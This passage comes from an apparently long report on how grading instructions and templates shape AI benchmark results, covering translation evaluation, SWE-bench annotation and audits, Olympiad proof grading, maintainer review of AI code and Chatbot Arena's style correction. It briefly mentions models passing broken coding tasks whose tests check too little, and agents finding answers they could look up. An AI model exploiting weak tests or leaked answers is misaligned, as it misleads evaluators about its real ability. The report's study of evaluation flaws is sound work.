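The grading template can also change which automatic scoring program looks like the best replacement for human graders. On the existing prompts, ratings from the five-point scale correlated better with TIFA (0.34) than with PyramidCLIP (0.27). But in side-by-side comparisons, PyramidCLIP picked the same image as people 64.3% of the time, and TIFA 41.7%.

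### Keeping only the prompts people agree on

Wiles and colleagues also restricted the comparison to "reliable" prompts. They kept a prompt only if disagreement between annotators was less than half the maximum for every model on every template except side by side, and dropped any prompt whose ratings on the five-point scale were all "unsure". This left 531 of the existing prompts and 725 of the skill prompts. Agreement on the held-out side-by-side template then rose in 11 of 12 model comparisons.

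Conflicts between templates became less common too. On the full set of existing prompts, at least two templates produced significant results in opposite directions for three of the six pairs of models. On the reliable prompts from that set, this happened for two pairs, still including Imagen and SD1.5. On the reliable skill prompts, the results from all four templates agreed for every pair.

The restriction works because the form matters most where people have a choice to make. If a prompt asks for "a green boat" and the image shows one, the image will do well on any template. But annotators were divided on prompts such as "a futuristic sculpture", where they must decide what counts as futuristic, and "a bottle of Irn-Bru", where they need to know what the drink looks like.

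The existing prompts with the highest disagreement were also longer, averaging 173 characters, compared with 54 for those with the highest agreement. Long prompts often described complex scenes, named particular places or products, or called for text in the image. A benchmark that removes such prompts will give more consistent results, but it will be a weaker test of whether a model can follow a demanding request.

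Removing ambiguous items can also decide how models rank, just as a grading rule can. In the invented example from the start of the report, model A gave 70 clearly right answers and 15 ambiguous ones, and model B gave 75 and 5. Suppose the 20 ambiguous answers concern different questions and the benchmark drops all 20 questions. If each model was right wherever the other was ambiguous, A now leads by 65 to 60. If B was instead wrong on the 15 questions where A was ambiguous, B leads by 75 to 65.

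Even on the reliable prompts, where the templates agreed about the models, scores from the other three templates predicted the side-by-side choice between images only about 71% of the time. A template good enough to rank models may therefore be a poor source of labels for individual answers.

### Scoring a translation or marking its errors

Researchers in machine translation have changed their forms several times. Much of this work takes place at the annual Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, where people evaluate competing systems in a shared task. The main protocols differ in how much annotators must record before they give a score:

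| Protocol | What the annotator does |
|---|---|
| Direct Assessment | Gives each translation one number |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error with its type and severity, from which a formula calculates the score |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks each error as minor or major, without its type, then gives a score from 0 to 100 |

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors using MQM. The resulting ranking of systems differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form, because the raters and the protocol both changed.

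A newer comparison has the same problem. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov et al., 2025) tests a more detailed protocol called RATE, with five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Professional translators using RATE marked 90% of the errors in WMT's own ESA annotations, which included only 21% of the errors marked with RATE. The gap was much smaller for a separate set of ESA annotations, where RATE captured 65% of the ESA errors and ESA captured 52% of the RATE errors. The difference between the two sets of ESA annotations suggests that the annotators mattered as well as the protocol.

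High coverage is also only partial evidence of quality, because an annotator who highlighted every word would cover all the errors that anyone else had found. Someone would have to check the additional marks against the source text to show that they were correct.

WMT used Direct Assessment with an added quality scale in 2022 and 2023 before switching to ESA, according to *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025). ESA was designed as a compromise in which annotators still look for errors but don't spend time classifying them. ESA was still the current protocol when Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proposed a successor in *Contrastive ESA*, using material from the 2025 shared task.

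### One translation at a time or several

Standard ESA shows one translation per screen. The new version shows several translations of the same document side by side, and annotators still mark the errors in each and score it separately. Zouhar and colleagues expected that an error in one translation would help people notice similar errors in the others, and that seeing a range of translations would help them judge each one. Annotators would also save time by reading the source text only once.

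The researchers first measured the effect of clearer guidance alone. They replaced ESA's continuous scale with steps of five points, described what each band of scores meant and added a tutorial, while still showing one translation at a time. The average gap between two professional translators' scores for the same text fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The work took slightly longer, and the ranking of systems was about as stable as before.

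In the main experiment, professional translators judged ten English–Japanese translations of each text, nine from machines and one from a person, with between one and four on the screen:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two annotators | Average gap when the same person rescored a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
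| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations on the screen at once. Compared with showing one, this cut annotation time by 31% and brought different annotators closer together, but it did not make individual annotators more consistent with themselves. Some of the closer agreement may reflect a narrower range of scores. The gap between the highest and lowest system averages fell from 22.4 points with one translation to 18.7 with three, which is proportionally about the same as the fall in disagreement between annotators.

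The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four together. Seeing the alternatives may have helped annotators recognise its strengths, but the study did not test whether the change was statistically significant, and only a point separated third place from fifth when translations appeared one at a time.

A simpler design would ask only which translation is better, as GDPval does when it has professionals rank pieces of office work. Annotators then don't have to decide what a score of 70 means. But when there are too many systems to show together, the results depend on which ones share a screen. A middling translation loses to two excellent ones and beats two poor ones, so researchers need a statistical model to work out an overall ranking. Contrastive ESA keeps an absolute score for each translation, so researchers can rank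 the systems by their average scores.

The other translations shown with a translation still have a small effect on its score. When a stronger translation was on the screen, a system's score was about half a point lower on average. Position on the screen made very little difference. Zouhar and colleagues chose the systems for each screen at random, which helps even out the effect of stronger translations.

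WMT (2026) adopted contrastive evaluation for its 2026 shared task and called it one of the year's largest changes. The organisers planned to have people evaluate all the systems except obviously bad outliers, without first using automatic scores to eliminate weak ones. To make this affordable, they planned to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on. Outputs from the remaining systems would then appear on the same screen as strong competitors more often, which could lower their scores slightly relative to systems judged mostly in the early rounds.

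The 2026 task also gave annotators additional instructions with each text and had them mark any failure of the translation to follow those instructions as an error. A difference between the 2025 and 2026 scores may therefore come from the new rule or the new screen as well as from better translation. These changes also affect automatic grading, because WMT planned to rank quality-prediction programs by how closely their scores correlated with the contrastive ESA scores.

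## What published benchmarks tell their annotators

Benchmark makers usually give every annotator the same instructions. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how the labels would have differed under other instructions. But published instructions show how benchmark makers try to handle ambiguous cases, and later audits sometimes reveal what annotators missed. SWE-bench Verified is especially useful because OpenAI released its full instructions, every annotator's labels and the rule for combining them.

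### What OpenAI asked the developers

Each SWE-bench item comes from a real change to an open-source Python project. Somebody reported a bug, and a contributor wrote a fix along with the tests that the benchmark now runs on models' fixes. Because the contributor wrote the tests with one fix in mind, the tests may reject others that work just as well.

In OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, developers had to imagine that they were experienced engineers who had the code and the report but could not ask anyone for clarification. They were to judge the report from its text alone, without following links or reading the discussion below it, since models would not see those either. They then rated the description and the tests:

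| Level | Is the description clear enough? | Would the tests accept every reasonable repair? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful repair requires | The tests cover all possible repairs |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation | The tests may miss some unusual repairs |
| 2 | It is vague, and a successful repair could mean several things | The tests may miss some perfectly reasonable repairs |
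| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check for something else |

Each level came with an example from a real project, and developers had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters. OpenAI also warned them about the most common problem, a test that depended on a function name, variable name or error message found only in the original repair. At the end, developers estimated how long the repair would take, reported any other major problem and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

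One example comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. An engineer could not tell from this whether the behaviour was a bug or intended. The tests required the function to warn users that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words that contributors had agreed on in a discussion the model would not see. OpenAI used this item to illustrate level 2 for descriptions and level 3 for tests.

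The boundary between levels 1 and 2 matters most, because OpenAI removed any item rated 2 on either question. For the tests, that boundary depends on whether the repairs they might reject are "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable", and a repair can be both. To help developers draw the line in the same place, OpenAI's engineers carefully labelled 50 items, and developers had to pass a test based on them, with detailed feedback, before they could take part. The instructions still didn't explain how to treat images in the report, and OpenAI later had to tell developers to assume that a model could see them.

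### One item with three different labels

In a hypothetical item, a user reports that a program crashes when they save an empty table. The original fix makes the program write an empty file, and the test checks that the file exists. Another engineer might have made the program show an error message instead of writing a file, and that fix would fail the test.

Suppose one developer thinks writing a file is the only natural repair, and rates the tests 0. A second thinks an error message would work but be an unusual choice, and rates them 1. A third thinks an error message would be perfectly reasonable, and rates them 2.

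| Rule | How it applies to 0, 1 and 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe label | The highest label is 2 | Item removed |
| Majority vote to keep or remove | Two of the three labels are below 2 | Item kept |

OpenAI had three developers label each item and used the most severe label. Suppose each developer gives a severe label to 60% of faulty items and, by mistake, to 15% of sound ones, and that their errors are independent. A faulty item then goes unflagged only if all three developers miss the fault, which happens 6% of the time (0.4³). However, 39% of sound items are wrongly flagged (1 − 0.85³), because a single mistaken label is enough.

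| | Most severe label | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items removed | 94% | 65% |
| Sound items removed | 39% | 6% |

The most-severe rule makes sense when items are plentiful and a faulty one does a lot of damage. A severe label removed an item even when the developer who gave it reported low confidence.

In the real data, 38.3% of items had a severe label for the description and 61.1% had one for the tests. OpenAI removed the 68.3% of items that had either of these labels or another problem that developers reported. It then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the difficult ones as possible.

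These percentages also show that at least 31% of all items had severe labels on both questions (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3). That overlap is unsurprising. OpenAI had told developers that fair tests must not depend on details missing from the description, and tests are more likely to do that when the description is sparse.

The 38.3% is the share of descriptions that at least one of the three developers considered too vague, not the share that developers generally did. On average, each developer gave severe labels to between about 13% of descriptions (if no two ever objected to the same item) and 38.3% (if all three agreed on every item). Anyone could use the published labels to find out where in this range the developers fell, and to rebuild the benchmark under a majority rule.

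### What later reviews found

OpenAI eventually concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer usefully measured models' coding ability, because of design faults and contamination (models may have seen the test material during training). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's 2026 audit of that benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

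The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, models must have passed some of the broken ones. This can happen, for example, when the tests check too little and an incomplete repair passes.

For the audit, an automated filter examined the tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task after training on the types of fault and on edge cases. They had to form their own opinion from the description, tests and original repair before they saw the automated analysis. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and were more likely than the agents to find several faults in the same task. The two groups differed most on tests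 that check too little, which engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and agents in 4.1%.

The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so their figure leaves out any faults that the filter missed. But people who know that a filter has flagged a task may be more willing to call it broken.

OpenAI's 2024 instructions were never tested on SWE-Bench Pro, which had different makers and a different checking process. But comparing them with the faults that reviewers later found in both SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified may help show whether clearer instructions would have caught those faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence on SWE-bench Verified. It used language models to search records of AI agents at work, and then had people check the results.

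| Fault | Found in | Did the 2024 instructions cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description omits | Both | Yes, at length |
| Description is misleading | Pro | Partly, through tests that "look for something different" |
| Tests check too little | Pro | Barely, through the words "too narrow/broad" and the question about other problems |
| Description gives away the repair | Verified | No |
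| Model can find the original repair in the project's history | Verified | No |

A direct question would probably have helped developers spot the faults in the last three rows. OpenAI headed its question about tests "False Negatives" and asked whether all reasonable repairs would pass, which directed developers' attention away from bad repairs that might also pass. Developers could also have noticed a description that gave away the repair if they had been asked to look for one. Access to the project's history is harder to spot on a form that shows only the description, the repair and the tests.

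The fault in the first row is more troubling. Mohl and colleagues found reasonable repairs in SWE-bench Verified that failed because of unstated expectations, such as the name of a directory. OpenAI had explained this kind of fault to developers and removed every item in which at least one of three developers thought it was serious. Better wording would probably not have caught the remaining cases, because the developers had to imagine every repair that somebody else might write. The 2026 audits had the advantage of drawing on models' actual attempts. Showing annotators a few failed repairs may therefore help more than adding another paragraph of guidelines, though nobody has compared the two.

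OpenAI blames much of the trouble on the tasks' origin in open-source projects, where contributors write reports and tests for one another, often with a long discussion in between, rather than as self-contained exam questions. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

### A level for doubtful cases

Mohl and colleagues faced ambiguous cases of their own when they checked the AI programs' findings. Five people graded the agents' records for four kinds of fault, including answers that the agent could look up and tools that did not work. They used this scale:

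| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence | No sign of a fault |
| 1 | Potential | Ambiguous signs that prove nothing |
| 2 | Clear | A definite fault that does not seem to affect the result |
| 3 | Impactful | A definite fault that changes whether the agent passes |

Level 1 was meant for doubtful cases, which the graders discussed as a group until they agreed. In one case that the grader scored 1, the agent had to break into a website and did so with a secret key memorized from its training data. The key could be a leaked answer or the sort of public knowledge that a human expert would use.

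Level 1 on the scale marks doubtful cases, but the main analysis counts only levels 2 and 3 as faults. Of 298 records that people graded for access to the answers, 32 received a 2 or 3, and another 31 received a 1. Counting the doubtful cases as faults would therefore raise the share with a fault from 11% to 21%.

The levels also combine the grader's confidence with the severity of the fault. A grader who suspects that the agent copied the whole answer, but can't prove it, has to choose 1, which is lower than the level for a proven but harmless fault. OpenAI's form avoided this by asking about severity and confidence separately.

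Group discussion gives every case a final label, but it can hide how much the graders disagreed at the start. Mohl and colleagues report that graders often disagreed reasonably, and warn against treating the labels as definitive. In the final round, graders could also see the AI programs' findings while grading, which may have brought their labels closer to those findings.

### Example answers for every grade

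*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turns a detective board game into a reasoning benchmark. Models and people read about a case, visit locations to collect clues and answer questions such as how the victim died. Graders give each answer 0 if nothing in it is correct, 1 if some elements are correct but most are not, 2 if most are correct, and 3 if all are.

This scale has no clear grade for an answer that is half right. Suppose a question asks who stole a necklace and how they got into the house, and an answer names the right thief but the wrong way in. Half of the elements are correct, so neither "some but not most" nor "most" fits well. A general rule could settle this, but graders would still have to decide what counts as an element in each question.

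Leelawat and Griffin gave their graders two or three sample answers for each grade on every question. Five people then graded a test set independently, and on average two graders gave the same grade 88.6% of the time. Their grades differed by a root mean square of 0.40, which implies that most disagreements were by one grade and few were larger.

This is high agreement for a four-point scale, but we can't tell whether the sample answers produced it, because no comparison group graded without them. The researchers also wrote the samples and the test answers, so the test answers may have resembled the samples more than a model's answers would. The figure is also not corrected for chance agreement.

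Writing samples for every question was feasible because the benchmark has only 37 questions with fairly short answers. It would be a lot of work for a benchmark with thousands.

### Annotators who write their own rubrics

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave annotators much more freedom. Their benchmark has 615 questions from business school case studies, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with colleagues. A language model writes a checklist of criteria for each question based on the instructor's solution, and an AI grader counts how many an answer meets.

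To check this process, three people with experience of grading business cases each wrote their own checklist. They had the case, the question and the instructor's solution, but had not seen the model's answer, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to it. Each then graded the answer with their checklist, and only then saw the automatic checklist and score.

All three people completed the same ten assignments. Their checklists had 10.7 criteria on average, and two people's checklists for the same question typically differed in length by three or four criteria. Their scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other in 46.7% of comparisons. In one case, the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

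Two graders could apply their checklists perfectly and still disagree completely because they decided differently what a good answer should contain. For example, an answer might recommend that a company enter a new market and give five good reasons but no figures. It would score 100% on a checklist that asks for those five reasons and 0% on one that asks for five calculations. Having the instructor's solution did not prevent this, since the graders still had to choose which parts of the solution were essential.

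The annotators were much more tolerant of the automatic checklists than these scores might suggest. They rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 96% of comparisons they judged the automatic checklist either closely aligned with their own or different but still valid. Apparently, several checklists can be reasonable for the same question. The annotators may also have approved some checklists because accepting a finished one takes less effort than finding fault with it, as with the prefilled figures that Beck and colleagues studied.

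Using one checklist for everybody would remove the disagreement about criteria, but the benchmark's score would then depend on which reasonable checklist was chosen. The rank correlation between the automatic and human scores was only 0.54. Patel and colleagues consider this good enough to track progress across models but not to establish the right score for a single answer. Ten assignments are very little evidence even for the claim about tracking progress.

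The gap between 88.6% agreement on detective questions and 46.7% on business cases doesn't establish that sample answers work better than personal rubrics, because nobody assigned annotators or questions to these methods at random. A short answer about a murder weapon is easier to grade than a long business analysis, whatever the instructions. The first figure also counts identical grades on a four-point scale, while the second counts percentages within ten points of each other. A fair test would give both kinds of guidance to similar annotators for the same answers.

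### Grading Olympiad proofs with and without the marking scheme

The central question in a 2025 dispute about mathematics was who had access to the guidelines. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a competition for school students with six problems worth seven points each. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal.

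OpenAI arranged its own grading. According to a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, and OpenAI finalised the scores once all three agreed. Willison also quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the IMO's own coordinators, who decide contestants' marks, had graded and certified the company's results.

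*a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* explains that, to keep marks consistent, coordinators use confidential marking schemes, input from the teams' leaders, and discussion with other coordinators and the people in charge of each problem. OpenAI's graders lacked this process. The coordinator was disappointed to see representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to grade proofs on the spot, and complained that there had been no formal agreement about how AI could take part.

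BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* reports the argument that followed. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said nobody could claim a gold-medal performance without an evaluation based on the organisers' grading guideline. OpenAI replied that its graders understood the grading system. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had declined when the IMO approached it months earlier about a formal mathematics competition, and had not known that the IMO was running an informal test with Google.

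Luong's objection matters because the score of 35 points was the minimum for gold, according to Scientific American, so losing a single point for a gap in one proof would have changed the medal. Experienced mathematicians can agree that a proof has a small gap and still disagree about whether to deduct a point, and a marking scheme exists partly to settle such disagreements.

The missing scheme also arguably made little difference. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems, and five full solutions are worth exactly 35 points. A marking scheme is most useful when graders have to decide how many points an unfinished argument deserves, and less useful when a proof is complete and correct. OpenAI also posted the proofs online, so other mathematicians could check them for gaps.

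Both companies' models scored 35, but the graders assessed different proofs, so the equal scores do not show that the two grading methods were equivalent. To compare the methods, both groups would have to grade the same proofs without seeing each other's marks. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in the newsletter The Sizzle, warned more broadly against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, when the companies had chosen their own test methods.

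### How often papers publish their instructions

Most research papers publish less about their annotation than OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,603 papers from major language-processing conferences and one journal, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks, ranging from building datasets to evaluating models.

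| What the paper reports | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| The guidelines themselves | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Readers can usually find out who the annotators were, but for about two thirds of the tasks they can't check which guidelines the annotators followed. Papers consistently reported less about annotation used to evaluate a model than about annotation used to build a dataset. For evaluations, they more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control, even though a paper's main claim may rest on the evaluation.

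For the survey, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details from each paper, after checking it against 72 tasks that people had labelled. The model matched the final human labels about as well as the human annotators had matched each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 compared with 0.59). But people agreed less on some questions, including whether guidelines were available, because papers often describe this vaguely. The 34.1% is therefore less certain than it looks. It may also be too high for the field as a whole, because the researchers selected papers that mentioned annotation or human evaluation in their titles or abstracts. Papers may also leave out training that their annotators received.

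In 2022, the conferences introduced a checklist that asked authors to consider how they report annotation. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but it improved more slowly after 2022. The slowdown does not show that the checklist failed, because all the conferences introduced it at about the same time, leaving no comparable group of papers without it, and authors may already have been responding to a similar checklist from another conference the year before. The slowdown also occurred among papers that built datasets, so it is not explained by growth in the number of model evaluations, which report annotation less well.

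Missing instructions make it hard to repeat a human evaluation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research by Belz and colleagues, who found that many evaluations could not be fully reproduced because the papers left out essential information about annotators, materials, instructions and procedures. The title of the 2023 paper by Belz and colleagues also mentions authors who did not respond and flaws in the original experiments.

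Researchers can try to reconstruct missing instructions, as Jakobsen and colleagues did for one of their four guidelines on identifying arguments. But if new annotators then give different labels, the original result may have been unreliable, or the reconstructed instructions may have asked for something slightly different. To tell which, researchers would need to give new annotators the original instructions and see how much the labels change.

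## Standardised grading compared with conditions close to real use

Researchers who have a benchmark's full instructions can repeat its grading, but they may not learn how people would judge the same work in practice. For example, a software project's developers may reject a repair that passes every test because it doesn't follow the project's conventions for naming, layout or documentation. Benchmark makers therefore have to decide how closely grading should resemble real use. Standardised conditions give every annotator the same instructions, template and information, while deployment-like conditions let people judge outputs much as they would in real use, by their own working standards.

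The best argument for standardised conditions is that they make scores comparable. If graders apply their own standards, a higher score than last year's might come from better models or more lenient graders. When both years are graded by the same fixed rule, a change in the rule can't explain the difference.

The best argument for grading under conditions close to real use is that nobody can write down everything experienced users care about. If a grading rule leaves out something important, annotators will consistently label the wrong quality, and hiring more of them won't reveal the omission. People also won't consult the benchmark's guidelines before deciding whether to use a model's work.

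### Would the project accept the code?

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared standardised grading with review by project maintainers on items from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's own grading is fully standardised, and Epoch AI explains that one set of tests checks that the fault is gone while another checks that code which worked before still works. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes. Two of them worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a software testing tool). The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, all now well behind the best.

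METR told the maintainers to review each change as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. They also had to work without the project's automatic checks, which would not run on the old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. They also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%, and rated their confidence. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

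To find out how harsh the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 of the original human-written repairs, chosen at random. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them in the study. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automated scores needed no adjustment, because every human repair passes the tests.

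METR reports a gap of 34.9 percentage points between the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance rate before the adjustment, and 24.2 points after it. Together, these two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

| | Pass the automated tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

These rates count any change that failed the tests as rejected. That seems reasonable, because in a small check of 27 items, maintainers found that only one item had a failed change that was a valid repair.

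The adjustment is less certain. Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if maintainers reject 32% of sound changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept an unsound one. But maintainers may have treated the two kinds of change differently, especially if they recognised a repair that was already in their project. The sample is also small. With 47 changes, sampling error alone means the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty, so the 24.2-point figure is less precise than it looks, though even a 16-point gap is large.

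### What the gap contains

Part of the gap arises because maintainers also judge code quality, which the tests never check. They rejected some changes because, for example, the code was wordy or did not follow the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the automated score rose substantially while the acceptance rate barely changed.

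Maintainers rejected other changes that had passed the tests because they did not fix the reported fault or because they broke other code. The tests are meant to catch such failures, and a better set could do so without making the grading conditions closer to real use.

Differences between reviewers also matter. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Because Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer, the study can't show whether pytest's larger gap comes from stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different changes, so it also can't show how often they would have agreed.

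Finally, the models had only one attempt. Open-source maintainers often request revisions before accepting a change, and human contributors usually respond. If METR counted every change that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the raw gap would fall by about a third, from 34.9 to 23.8 points. A round of feedback might well have made those changes acceptable. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems.

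The choice of standard has an even larger effect on some figures derived from the scores. METR estimated how long a person would take to do tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements, though METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

### Fixed tasks and professional judgement

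GDPval combines standardised tasks with the standards of professionals, who ranked finished pieces of office work and had to justify their rankings in detail. According to The Decoder, they could rate the model's work "better", "as good as" or "worse" in each comparison with the human professional's work. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), graders used detailed rubrics, but Patwardhan and colleagues mention only ranking and written justifications in describing the procedure. They also say that graders often considered style, layout and appearance as well as correctness, so a lawyer could mark down a memo for something that no guideline mentions.

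The researchers removed model names from the files but left the writing unchanged, so the models' identities were only partly hidden. Some models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Changing the style would have hidden their identities better, but graders would then have judged altered text instead of what the models produced.

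Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores, with a tie worth half a point. They then averaged this over all pairs of graders for each piece of work. If two graders prefer the model and a third prefers the human, one pair agrees fully and the other two pairs don't agree at all, so agreement is one third. Agreement is also one third if one grader prefers the model, one prefers the human and one calls it a tie.

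Because this measure does not correct for chance, agreement depends on how good the model is. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked winners at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875²), more than the 71% agreement between the real experts. At a win rate of 50%, the random graders would agree only half the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to these models' work being easier to tell apart from a human's. Chance may also be part of the reason, so agreement could fall as models approach human quality even if graders are just as careful.

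A comparison also can't show whether the losing work was usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they judged GPT-5's work to be better. A manager deciding whether to use the model needs ratings like these, because a model can lose most comparisons and still produce work that is good enough.

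The tasks were tidier than real work. Graders considered 89% of them well specified, and models got the full context at the start. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Realistic grading therefore can't make up for requests that are clearer than the ones people write at work.

### Judging a model by its reputation

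METR and GDPval both tried to hide who had done the work. In ordinary use, people usually know which model they are using and have heard something about it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects people's ratings.

Researchers randomly assigned 162 American crowd workers to one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a page introducing a weak, middling or strong model from the same family. A third saw the model they had been assigned. Another third saw a stronger one, so their model was oversold, and the rest saw a weaker one, so theirs was undersold. Everyone then worked with their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

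Participants rated the model before and after these tasks. These were the average ratings beforehand:

| Rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold | Oversold vs undersold, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Intelligent (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

After the tasks, ratings fell in the oversold group and rose in the undersold group, but a gap remained even though the design gave the oversold group weaker models on average. The strength of the real model significantly affected the quality of what people produced (a standardised effect of 0.44), but the description did not (0.14).

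Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The quality of the finished work had almost no relationship with the change in rated usefulness (−0.01) and a weak, non-significant one with the change in rated intelligence (0.11). Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted both changes much better (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence), as did the change in the person's confidence about doing such tasks with the model (0.47 and 0.36).

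The comparison between these predictors is weaker evidence than the experiment. Someone who has just said that a model fell short of expectations is likely to rate it lower, so those two answers partly measure the same opinion. The quality scores came from GPT-5 and correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores (the human raters agreed with each other no better). Measurement error makes relationships look weaker, so users may have noticed quality more than the study could detect. But because it used random assignment, the experiment does show that a few lines of description affected ratings and that using the model did not fully correct this.

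Whether a model's reputation influencing ratings counts as an error depends on what the benchmark measures. A company predicting customer satisfaction would want to include that influence, since its customers will know the model's name. For a benchmark of capability, Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or asking people what they expect, so that researchers can account for their expectations.

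### Voting without guidelines

Public arenas hide the models' names but leave almost everything else to the user. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Arena's *FAQ* says that anyone may vote and that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, but it gives no criteria for choosing an answer. The voter is usually the person who wanted the answer, and so may know better than a hired annotator whether it helped. However, a voter who doesn't know the right answer can't easily tell when a persuasive one is wrong.

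Voters also respond to presentation. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction for this. Arena's rankings use a statistical model that gives each AI model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. The correction adds a term for style:

$$
\log \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z
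$$

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *γ* is how strongly that difference predicts votes. For length, *z* is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A 20-word difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words (20/60 = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 words (20/1,020 = 0.02). If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the style term accounts for those wins and the model's estimated strength falls.

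Length mattered far more than headings, bold text or lists. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025, Arena added emoji and tone to the style features it corrected for. Answers with a very positive tone had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, and the new correction lowered the rank of more effusive models, such as Grok-3.

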